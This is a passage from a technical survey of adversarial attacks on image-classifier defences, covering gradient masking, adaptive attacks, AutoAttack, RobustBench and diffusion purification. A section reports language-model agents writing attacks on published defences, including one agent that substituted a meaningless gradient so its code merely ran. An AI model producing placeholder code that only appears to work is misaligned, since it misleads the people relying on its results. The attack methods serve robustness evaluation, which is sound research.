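Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested GBZ as one of thirteen recent defences. They worked from its released code, which computes a score for each class k and each sampled code as follows:

score = −(image reconstruction error) − (label loss for k) + log prior − log posterior

The label loss is the cross-entropy between class k and the label that a second decoder predicts from the code. The prior and posterior terms correct for the codes being sampled from the encoder. The classifier exponentiates the scores, averages them over the ten codes and takes the logarithm to get the logit for class k.

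Early experiments confirmed that the usual attacks struggled, even with more PGD steps and more samples. Tramèr and colleagues then tried random perturbations with many restarts, which reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50% after a few thousand attempts. This worked because the classifier's randomness made it misclassify an unmodified test image 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it was misclassified.

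That trick reveals a flaw but does not produce an image that reliably fools the model. To find such an image, Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms across classes and found that only the label loss mattered, because the other three hardly differed. This fits GBZ's design, in which neither decoder receives the class as an input.

They then ran standard PGD on the label loss for the true class alone, averaging over 100 codes at each step instead of 10. The defence kept its original setting of ten codes, and its accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST at ε = 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The gradients needed for a successful attack were already available, but PGD on the full output had mixed them with large, noisy terms that barely affected the decision. SPSA had estimated a gradient of the same mixture.

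Tramèr and colleagues also point out a warning sign in the original evaluation. Attacks failed to reduce accuracy to zero on MNIST even at ε = 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every digit into the same grey square.

The detector caught only 20% of the adversarial MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones, although the attack was not designed to evade it. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues then found a simpler attack that fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. They changed the image until its VGG16 features closely matched those of a real photograph from another class, so the rest of the model received almost the same input from both images. On MNIST, each adversarial image succeeded with 90% probability when the codes were random, and the attack succeeded on every image when the codes were fixed.

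The result is weaker evidence about ABS than it might appear, because GBZ contains a decoder trained to predict labels, and in practice that decoder made the decision, much as in an ordinary network. ABS has no such decoder and relies entirely on how well each digit's model can reconstruct the image. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks also work on ABS.

### Differentiating through the search

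*On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) introduces an inversion attack designed for ABS. The attack differentiates through only the end of the search for the latent code, not the whole search.

1. Find the best code z* for the current image with an ordinary optimiser.
2. Take five steps in the reverse direction, away from z*.
3. Descend again to z*, and differentiate through this short path to see how z* depends on the image.
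4. Use the result to update the image, with an objective that balances the size of the perturbation against the margin between classes.

A short path avoids the vanishing gradient and heavy computation of a path with hundreds of steps. The attack also needs only one search per update, compared with 50 for an NES estimate with 50 samples.

Chen and colleagues trained their own versions of ABS to tell 3s from 5s and measured the average L2 distortion on MNIST; a smaller distortion means a stronger attack. For comparison, they ran a version of Latent Descent with the same objective as their own attack.

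| Numbers in the latent code | Inversion attack | Latent Descent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.85 | 6.16 |
| 16 | 4.14 | 5.65 |
| 32 | 3.90 | 5.34 |

The inversion attack found perturbations 21–27% smaller. These distances use pixel values from −1 to 1. Halving them converts them to a scale from 0 to 1 and makes the first row about 2.4 and 3.1. Even then, they are not directly comparable with the median of 2.3 for the original model, which distinguished ten digits and used a different network.

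Part of the improvement may come from the inversion attack's two starting points rather than from differentiating through the search. The attack starts once from the original image and once from an image that the decoder can produce, and keeps the smaller perturbation. Differentiating through the search accounts for the dependence of z* on the image, but ABS scores a digit by the same quantity that the search optimises, so at an exact optimum this dependence contributes nothing to the gradient.

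Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that Latent Descent overstates how far away the nearest adversarial examples are. It does not overturn the original L2 result, which combined many attacks and did not depend on Latent Descent. Chen and colleagues found that ABS remained about as robust as adversarial training.

They also found that ABS became easier to fool as the latent code grew longer. The model for 3s could generate a convincing 5 with a code of 32 numbers but not with one of eight, because some regions of the 32-number latent space produced images unlike anything in its training data. Restricting the search to common codes did not help significantly. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a Berkeley thesis, treats the same problem as a central obstacle to using generative classifiers on complex images, since a model flexible enough to generate any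 photograph of a cat may also be able to generate one of a dog.

### Confident mistakes in a nearly perfect model

Better generative models may not be the remedy. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) prove that a nearly perfect model of each class does not guarantee the best possible decisions, although a perfect one would. Their counterexample relies on the fact that almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies just beneath its surface.

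Suppose images have 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10. Almost all class 0 images lie in a shell between distances 1 and 1.01 from the centre, and one in 1,000 lies inside the ball of radius 1. Almost all class 1 images lie in a distant shell, and one in a million lies inside the ball. An image inside the ball is therefore 1,000 times more likely to belong to class 0 than to class 1.

A model might fit class 1 exactly but spread class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01. The share of that ball's volume within radius 1 is 1.01⁻³⁰⁷², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The model therefore confidently misclassifies points within radius 1, where it assigns class 1 a probability about 19 million times that of class 0.

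The model is still an excellent fit by the usual measure. Its average log-likelihood over images and labels together is only about 0.01 below a perfect model's. But nearly every class 0 image, and so almost half of all the data, lies within 0.01 of the region where the model errs, so an attacker can cause an error by moving the image slightly inwards. A detector that rejects improbable images won't catch the altered image, because the model assigns it a higher probability than the original.

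Fetaya and colleagues chose this geometry to make the proof work, and real photographs may not resemble it. The proof rules out a general guarantee but does not show that any particular image classifier is vulnerable.

### The collapse on CIFAR-10

Fetaya and colleagues built classifiers from a flow model, a generative network whose steps can all be reversed. This lets the model compute p(x|y) exactly, and it has an ordinary gradient. The classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10. A detector rejected any image whose likelihood fell below a threshold.

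The attackers then tried to fool classifier and detector together. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded without detection, across two versions of the model:

| Dataset and L2 limit | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | 14–17% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 33/255 | 3–6% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack that used exact gradients almost always failed, while the attack that used only labels succeeded every time. The threshold rejected more than a fifth of genuine CIFAR-10 test images but none of these adversarial examples.

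The zero for MNIST is misleading. When the Boundary Attack was run against the classifier alone, 36–43% of its examples also evaded the detector. Adding detector evasion to the attack's objective made it less effective, so an evaluator who reported only that version, expecting it to be stronger, would have missed these examples.

Fetaya and colleagues traced the difference between the datasets to the images that lie between two classes. The modified Boundary Attack starts from a real image of the target class and moves towards the original. When the researchers blended pairs of real images in varying proportions, every blend stayed above the detection threshold for 0.5% of MNIST pairs and 100% of CIFAR-10 pairs. The CIFAR-10 model assigned the blends slightly higher probability, on average, than the real photographs. On MNIST the attack would have had to cross a region that the detector rejects,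 which it did not have to do on CIFAR-10.

The training objective helps explain this. Naming one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits of information, while the flow model needs roughly 10,000 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 image. A model trained to maximise likelihood therefore gains very little from getting the class right. Its log-likelihood for an image is almost the same with the wrong label as with the right one, even when it classifies with great confidence, because a lead of only about 20 bits over each of the other classes gives the right class a probability of 99.999%.

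To check that this was the cause, Fetaya and colleagues put MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified the digits with 98% accuracy, but it now had to use most of its capacity to model the backgrounds. As on CIFAR-10, it assigned blends of two images probabilities as high as those of real images. Success on plain MNIST digits may therefore depend on the images containing little besides the digit.

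A preliminary version of ABS reached only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, too low for a comparable test. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) narrowed the accuracy gap with discriminative classifiers, reaching the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy of any generative classifier at the time, but its models were still prone to adversarial perturbations. *Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) applied adversarial training to the generative model itself. The resulting classifier was about as robust to small perturbations as an adversarially trained softmax network of similar size, and much more robust to perturbations larger than those used in training.

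## Adversarially trained classifiers and the standard test suites (2018–2026)

Athalye and colleagues re-tested the defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found no obfuscated gradients in adversarial training. Unlike JPEG compression or PixelDefend, adversarial training adds no step that lacks a useful derivative. But a network can also learn to mask its gradients during training. Estimated gradients offer a way to check for this masking, which is not visible in the network's code.

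### SPSA against PGD

Uesato and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with the recipe of Mądry and colleagues and attacked it at ε = 8. They did not expect masking, but they reasoned that if the loss surface were very uneven, SPSA's finite probes might find better directions than exact gradients. PGD left the network with 47% accuracy and SPSA left it with 51%. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. These three figures fix the whole comparison:

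| | SPSA finds an error | SPSA finds none |
|---|---|---|
| PGD finds an error | 48.8% | 4.2% |
| PGD finds none | 0.2% | 46.8% |

Adding SPSA to the evaluation lowers robust accuracy from 47% to 46.8%, a difference of two images on a test set of 1,000. Uesato and colleagues also compared the two attacks' final margins on each image and found that they were similar for almost all images.

This fits two earlier findings. PGD runs from 100,000 random starts had ended at similar losses, and PGD had come close to the true worst case on networks small enough for a solver to find it. Uesato and colleagues still called their evidence "far from conclusive", and they were right to, because PGD and SPSA both search locally. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, attacks using exact and estimated gradients agreed under L2 perturbations, but both missed most of the adversarial examples. The agreement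 has been much more reliable on CIFAR-10, where the stronger AutoAttack suite later reduced the original network's accuracy to about 44%, compared with 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

Adversarial training depends on usable gradients. Seven steps of PGD with exact gradients take seven forward and backward passes for each training image, each time the image is used. Replacing PGD with SPSA, at 8,192 directions per step, would require 114,688 classifications instead.

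### Training methods that hide the gradient

A network can lower its loss on adversarial training images by moving its decision boundaries away from the images or by reshaping the loss so that the training attack searches in the wrong direction. The second is easy when the attack takes only one step.

Suppose an attacker can move along a line from t = −1 to t = 1, with the clean image at t = 0. The attacker wants to raise g(t) = t − 3t³, and the classifier errs wherever g exceeds 1. The slope at the clean image is 1, so FGSM jumps to t = 1, where g is −2. Training against FGSM would treat this image as safe, even though the classifier errs at t = −1, where g is 2.

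PGD with small steps from the clean image does little better, because it stops at a low peak at t = 1/3, where g is 0.22. Small steps reach t = −1 only from starting points below −1/3. These make up a third of the range, so ten random starts would all miss the error about 2% of the time. A central difference at t = 0 gives a slope of 1 − 3δ², which turns negative, and so points toward t = −1, once the probe size δ exceeds about 0.58.

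In 2017 Florian Tramèr and others showed that single-step adversarial training masks gradients unless the attack starts from a random point. Later work found that even the random start can fail. In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD may fall to almost zero partway through training while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high.

Researchers still use single-step methods because they need little computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes one that reaches high robust accuracy when training doesn't collapse, but training collapses half the time. With an added safeguard, none of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, which is 0.46 points above the strongest earlier fast method listed in the paper. A multi-step method that needs several times as much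 computation still does better.

Ensemble adversarial training is meant to discourage gradient masking. It computes the perturbed training images on other, fixed networks, so the network being trained cannot weaken them by distorting its own loss. But the network then learns to resist transferred examples, which are weaker than examples computed against it directly. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked such networks with iterated gradient estimates, using only the networks' output scores, and reported success rates above 70%. Resistance to transfer attacks therefore did not imply resistance to black-box attacks in general.

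Logit pairing adds a penalty to adversarial training when a clean image and its perturbed version get different logits. Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed it in 2018 and reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted PGD at ε = 16/255, up from a previous best of 1.5%. Within months, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye reduced accuracy to 0.6% with a stronger version of the same attack. The penalty had made the loss surface bumpier, so short runs of PGD stopped too early.

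TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training from 2019, is a less clear-cut case. It minimises

L(x, y) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and β sets the weight on keeping those probabilities stable. The published CIFAR-10 network scored about 56% in its designers' tests and 53% under AutoAttack. A gap of three points suggests a slightly weak test, not a broken defence. However, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some training runs produce networks whose PGD accuracy is far above their AutoAttack accuracy, and traced this to gradient masking. Small batches, a low β, a high learning rate and a larger number of classes all made it more likely. The recipe alone therefore does not tell an evaluator whether a particular network masks its gradients.

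### k-winners-take-all

In 2020 Chang Xiao and colleagues set out to mask gradients. An ordinary network passes each layer's outputs through an activation function that sets negative values to zero. They replaced this with a k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) function, which keeps the k largest outputs in the layer and sets the rest to zero.

With k = 1, for instance, the outputs (3.0, 2.9, 1.0) become (3.0, 0, 0). If the second output rises by 0.2, the result is (0, 3.1, 0). A tiny change in the image can therefore switch on a different set of neurons and make the network's scores jump. The derivative only describes changes that occur while the same neurons stay on, so it doesn't reflect the jump.

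Xiao and colleagues reported their strongest results when each layer kept a tenth of its outputs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for a normally trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They used transfer attacks and gradient-based attacks of 20 to 40 steps, but no score-based or decision-based attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They plotted the margin along a random direction and found that it stayed roughly constant, then jumped to a new level and stayed there, all within changes of 0.1% of the input. They concluded that an attacker should measure the loss over a much wider region. Their final attack used 20,000 Gaussian perturbations per step, with a standard deviation of 8/255, and ran for 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the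 normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

The formula they print does not match their explanation of why it works. With M for the number of perturbations, σ for their standard deviation and L for the loss, it reads

g(x) = (2 / σM) Σ [ ∇L(x + δ) + ∇L(x − δ) ]

where the sum runs over M/2 random perturbations δ. This is an average of exact gradients at noisy points, multiplied by a constant that a signed step ignores. The accompanying text, however, describes a black-box attack that estimates gradients from finite differences. In the same notation that would be

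g(x) = (1 / σ²M) Σ [ L(x + δ) − L(x − δ) ] δ

For a smooth loss, the two formulas have the same expected value apart from the constant, but they differ when the loss has jumps. On the staircase classifier, the exact gradient is zero at every noisy point, so the first formula gives zero however many points the attacker uses, while the second gives the slope of the smoothed staircase. Averaging exact gradients might help a little against k-WTA, whose flat stretches are not perfectly flat, but it misses the jumps, which account for most of the change in the loss. The printed formula is therefore probably a mistake, and the reported results probably come from finite differences.

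This attack's probes typically move each pixel value by about 0.03, the full perturbation limit, compared with 0.01 for SPSA. The attack also needs two million classifications per image, so only an evaluator with a copy of the network could run it.

An ordinary adversarially trained network keeps 45–50% accuracy at this limit, so adding k-WTA removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was too weak to make the network much more robust.

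### Lessons from thirteen defences

k-WTA was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Most of the thirteen came from designers who had tried to attack them adaptively. By the paper's count, the share of new defences tested this way had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The attacks that succeeded used no new techniques. They were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss.

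Choosing which function to differentiate was a large part of attacking these defences. One defence ended with log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Once this function was removed, the attack succeeded. In the deep Bayes classifier, one of the four terms in the score determined the classification, so attacking that term was enough to fool the classifier.

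The choice of the attack's objective also mattered. "The Odds are Odd" proposed a detector that adds noise to an image and checks how far the logits move. PGD pushes an image deep into the wrong class and leaves the network unusually confident, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops just over the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label. The detector can catch both, with a claimed detection rate of 71.4% for adversarial examples.

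Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted each image until its logits matched those of a real photograph from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none, which is below its false-positive rate on clean images. The detector's designers had also averaged over noise, but their objective rewarded suspiciously high confidence, so a better optimiser would not have helped them.

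Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The same year, other researchers published an automatic test that exposed weaknesses in dozens of defences.

### Square Attack

Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and colleagues introduced Square Attack in a 2019 preprint. It uses the model's scores to guide a random search and never estimates a gradient.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and shift each colour in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
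2. Pick a square at a random place in the image.
3. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random, and set every pixel in the square to its original value plus that shift.
4. Query the classifier. Keep the change if the margin fell, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat from step 2, shrinking the square on a fixed schedule, until the classifier errs or the queries run out.

With AutoAttack's settings, the first squares cover 80% of the image, or about 29 pixels per side on CIFAR-10, and later ones shrink towards single pixels. Squares work well against most image classifiers because these classifiers apply small square filters across the picture, and a block of uniform colour shifts many neighbouring filter outputs together.

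Each proposal takes one query, whereas SPSA needs two for each direction and thousands of directions for a good estimate. The attack also doesn't divide a small difference by a small probe, so rounding does less harm. It moves every pixel value it changes to the edge of the permitted range. On the staircase, the first proposal moves the input from 0.43 to either 0.33 or 0.53, and 0.53 is an error. In the example with g(t) = t − 3t³, the attack tries t = −1 with probability one half, and the misleading slope at zero doesn't affect it.

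The attack needs some signal from the scores. If the margin is the same for almost every proposal, the scores give the search little guidance. If the classifier is randomized, the attack may keep an unhelpful change or discard a useful one by chance.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove two common faults from evaluations: badly chosen settings, and reliance on a single kind of attack. Evaluators do not tune it. The standard version runs four attacks:

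| Attack | Uses gradients | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Yes | PGD with a self-adjusting step size |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | Yes | The same, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn |
| Targeted FAB | Yes | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label |
| Square Attack | No | Random search with 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If the loss has not improved often enough, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. At each step, FAB treats the decision boundary near the current image as flat and moves to it, with a bias towards the original image.

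The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, deals with an overconfident network. Order the logits from highest to lowest as z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and let z_y be the logit of the correct class. The untargeted form is

DLR = −( z_y − max of the other logits ) / ( z₁ − z₃ )

If a classifier gives an image logits of 8, 5 and 4, with the correct class first, the second class is about a twentieth as probable as the first, and cross-entropy has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the classifier's logits by 100 does not change the label it gives any image, so its adversarial examples stay the same. But the second class's probability falls to e⁻³⁰⁰, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD stops. DLR is −3/4 in both cases because the factor of 100 cancels.

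AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, which saves time and shows how many images Square Attack broke after the others failed.

Croce and Hein applied the suite to more than 50 published models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Feature scattering, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, dropped from about 60% to 37% on CIFAR-10. Some defences fell almost to zero. Networks trained with ordinary multi-step PGD lost only a few points, which is further evidence that they don't mask their gradients.

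AutoAttack has since become the usual test for new defences, and Luo, Zhang and colleagues describe it as the default benchmark in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026). It runs the same four attacks on every defence, so it is not an adaptive attack, and it is less reliable against randomised purifiers.

### Warning signs, and when they mislead

The usual symptoms of masking are more useful as alarms than as all-clears.

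If a score-based attack finds errors that gradient-based attacks missed, the gradients are unhelpful or the gradient-based attack was badly run. The best evidence is a count of the images on which only the score-based attack succeeded, since average accuracies can hide them. Uesato and colleagues found two such images in 1,000. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square Attack found no errors that APGD had missed, and treats this as consistent with an absence of gradient masking.

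That evidence is consistent with the conclusion but doesn't prove it, because score-based attacks can fail too. On deep Bayes, SPSA did worse than PGD, and both missed most of the adversarial examples. Transfer attacks provide even weaker evidence. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

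A second warning sign is accuracy that stays above zero at a very large ε. At ε = 0.5 on MNIST, an attack can turn every digit into the same grey square, so if a deterministic classifier still gets many digits right, the attack is weak. A fall to zero is much less conclusive evidence that the attack is strong. At a large ε, PGD's random start may already have corrupted the image enough to change the label, so the attack succeeds without using a gradient. The same attack may fail at 8/255, where random noise rarely changes a label.

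Comparing attacks designed for different norms can expose a similar problem. In the original k-WTA tests, the Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks kept the L2 distance small, while the designers measured accuracy under an L∞ limit. Because of this mismatch, the two attacks should have done much worse than PGD, but they often came within a few percentage points of it, a sign that PGD was missing adversarial examples.

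The third alarm is a loss that fails to settle. On the networks of Mądry and colleagues, the loss rose steadily under PGD and levelled off after a few steps. On k-WTA it swung about even after hundreds of steps. One way to put a number on convergence is the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. With ∇L for the gradient at the current image x′ and x for the original,

FOSC = ε · ‖∇L‖₁ − (x′ − x) · ∇L

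FOSC is the most that the loss could still rise within the limit if the loss were linear. Suppose that ε is 8 and two pixel values have slopes of 3 and −1. If the attack has moved them by +8 and −8, FOSC is 32 − 32 = 0, and nothing remains to gain. If it has moved both by +8, FOSC is 32 − 16 = 16, because the second value should have gone down.

*Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing system, used FOSC to check for gradient masking and flagged 11 of 12 configurations already known to have it. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64% by the paper's own estimate. When the gradient is zero, both terms of FOSC vanish, which indicates perfect convergence, so the check would miss the staircase classifier. It would also miss the low peak at t = 1/3 in the earlier example, where PGD does converge, but to the wrong place. Random restarts help with the peak, and a wide finite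 difference helps with both.

### RobustBench and a disputed first place

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify an image. According to the paper, defences that break these rules and have no proof of robustness often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules exclude most purifiers, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN.

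The site also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and lists the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack score. In spring 2026, a different model ranked first in each column. The table shows the leading L∞ entries at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
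| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues (2023) | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | The same network with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse is an operator added to a network after adversarial training. When one of the network's internal values lies close to its average, the operator replaces it with the average. Small changes then have no effect on that value, but the gradient through it is also zero.

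Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. But under APGD with BPDA, which passes a gradient through the flat region, networks with MeanSparse score slightly lower on both datasets than the same networks without it. RobustBench ranks by the best known figure, so it puts Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 correction affects 218 of 10,000 images. AutoAttack had run Square Attack on all 218 without finding an adversarial example, so a score-based attack with a budget of 5,000 queries does not reliably detect mild masking. The correction is missing from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which still lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%.

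Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 44% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues to over 73%, whichever network is ranked first. The leading network is much larger, and its training used 300 million synthetic images. But robust models are less accurate on clean images, by an average of 7.6 points in Bunzel's comparison of 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with normally trained networks of the same or similar design. The gap was almost the same, 7.9 points, for the 41 models he could compare with a network of exactly the same design.

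*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly states that adversarial training still holds up against adaptive attacks but scales poorly to large models, and that a network trained against one kind of perturbation gains little protection against others.

### Attacks written by AI agents

Finding those 218 images with BPDA required someone to examine MeanSparse and work out which part to differentiate differently. AI systems have started to help with this kind of work. In July 2023 Nicholas Carlini described an attack that reduced the robustness of AI-Guardian, a published defence, from a claimed 98% to 8%. Carlini supplied the ideas and GPT-4 wrote all the code.

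Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, then tested how well language models could break defences on their own. They searched more than 600,000 research papers for image defences and picked 211 distinct ones with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 cleanly written defences from a teaching course.

An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy is less than half its clean accuracy. Even a perfect attacker might not break every defence by that standard. For example, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87% clean accuracy and about 44% under AutoAttack, so it would narrowly avoid counting as broken.

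Carlini and colleagues guided the agents through four stages. The best model on the real defences in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

The models failed most often at the first stage, before robustness was tested. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. At the second stage, the usual obstacle was a component with no obvious differentiable stand-in, which is the problem BPDA addresses. In one case the agent wrapped the whole component in a block and wrote a gradient for it that just returned the sum of the pixels, so the code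 ran but gave a useless direction. When a defence still had obfuscated gradients at the last stage, the model never worked out how to overcome them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching examples but only 6 of the 51 real defences. The teaching examples reimplement defences from the literature in cleaner code, which made them much easier to break. Success on them therefore did not reliably predict success against research code.

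The scores rose quickly. In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the teaching examples. All the agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching examples. Those models are now several generations old, so agents in late 2026 could probably do at least this well.

Even the 2025 results weaken the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In the March 2025 experiments, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so a designer could afford to run many before publishing. A failed attempt would still be weak evidence of robustness, because the agents failed most often on defences whose code or gradients were hard to work with, and those defences are the most likely to have inflated robustness scores.

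## Diffusion purification and its approximate gradients (2022–2024)

From 2022, the most prominent defences whose gradients were hard to compute were purifiers built on diffusion models, a newer kind of generative model. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) argued that diffusion models avoided the faults that had limited earlier purifiers, such as poor image quality. Their purifier, DiffPure, appeared to beat the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10.

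### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model starts from a recipe for ruining photographs. Each step shrinks every pixel value slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ ε

Here ε is fresh noise with variance 1, βₜ sets the amount of noise at step t, and pixel values run from −1 to 1. A common schedule has 1,000 steps, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the end almost nothing of the photograph remains. If ᾱₜ is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t, the steps combine into one:

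xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

A neural network ε_θ then learns to undo the damage. In training it receives a noisy image and the step number, predicts the noise ε, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖². To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step:

xₜ₋₁ = [ xₜ − βₜ ε_θ(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ) ] / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ z

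The last term adds a small amount of new noise z, so two runs from the same starting point give different images.

### DiffPure and guided purification

DiffPure starts this process partway through. It adds moderate noise to the input, runs the denoising steps from there, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, it uses the first 100 of the 1,000 noise levels. At that point the image has been scaled by √ᾱ, about 0.95, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, or 41 brightness levels. A perturbation of 8 levels shrinks to 7.6, which is less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation at any single pixel.

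Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy adversarial images get steadily closer as the noise increases, but their theorem does not establish how close they are after 100 steps. A perturbation that shifts all 3,072 values by 8 levels has an L2 length of about 420 levels after shrinking, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 41 levels. The noisy image therefore keeps a clear trace of the perturbation, and the defence relies on the denoising network to remove it. Adding more noise would hide the trace better but also destroy the content of the photograph.

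In the reported results, DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier had 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. With a larger classifier, its accuracy under attack was 71.29%. The best adversarially trained networks of the same two designs, trained without extra data, scored 65.24% and 66.60% on the same 512 images. DiffPure was also reported to resist L2 changes and small spatial distortions, which networks trained against L∞ changes resist poorly.

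Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a similar defence, GDMP, which purifies each image several times. To stop the image drifting away from the original, it adds guidance. At each denoising step it shifts the average of the next image by

−sΣ ∇D(xₜ, x_adv,t)

where D measures the difference between the current image and an equally noisy copy of the input, Σ is the variance of the step and s sets the strength. The input is close to the clean photograph, so staying near it should preserve the content. The obvious danger is that it preserves the perturbation too.

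GDMP's headline robust accuracy of 90.1% on CIFAR-10 comes from running PGD on the classifier alone, ignoring the purifier. Robust accuracy was 79.57% under BPDA with EOT and 87.44% under SPSA with 1,280 queries. Even if SPSA used all those queries to estimate a single gradient of a noiseless classifier, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient would be only about 0.4, and the purifier's noise lowers it further. The PGD and BPDA figures also describe slightly different defences. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that the PGD test used four purification rounds of 36 steps each, while the BPDA test used two rounds of 50.

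### Why the exact gradient seemed impractical

Nothing in the denoising loop lacks a derivative, unlike the rounding in JPEG compression or the discrete choices in PixelDefend. Once the random draws are fixed, the purifier is a long chain of neural networks, and the chain rule carries the gradient back one step at a time:

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ

Ordinary backpropagation needs memory in proportion to the number of denoising steps, because it stores the internal values of every layer at every step until the backward pass has used them. DiffPure takes 100 steps, but Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 into 40 gigabytes of memory.

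One purification uses about 310,000 random numbers, and the gradient changes with them, so the attack also needs EOT, which averages the gradient over several random draws. With 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, attacking one image takes 400,000 forward and backward passes through the denoising network. Lee and Kim estimated that even an experiment on a purifier with 30 network calls would take almost ten days on one A100 graphics card.

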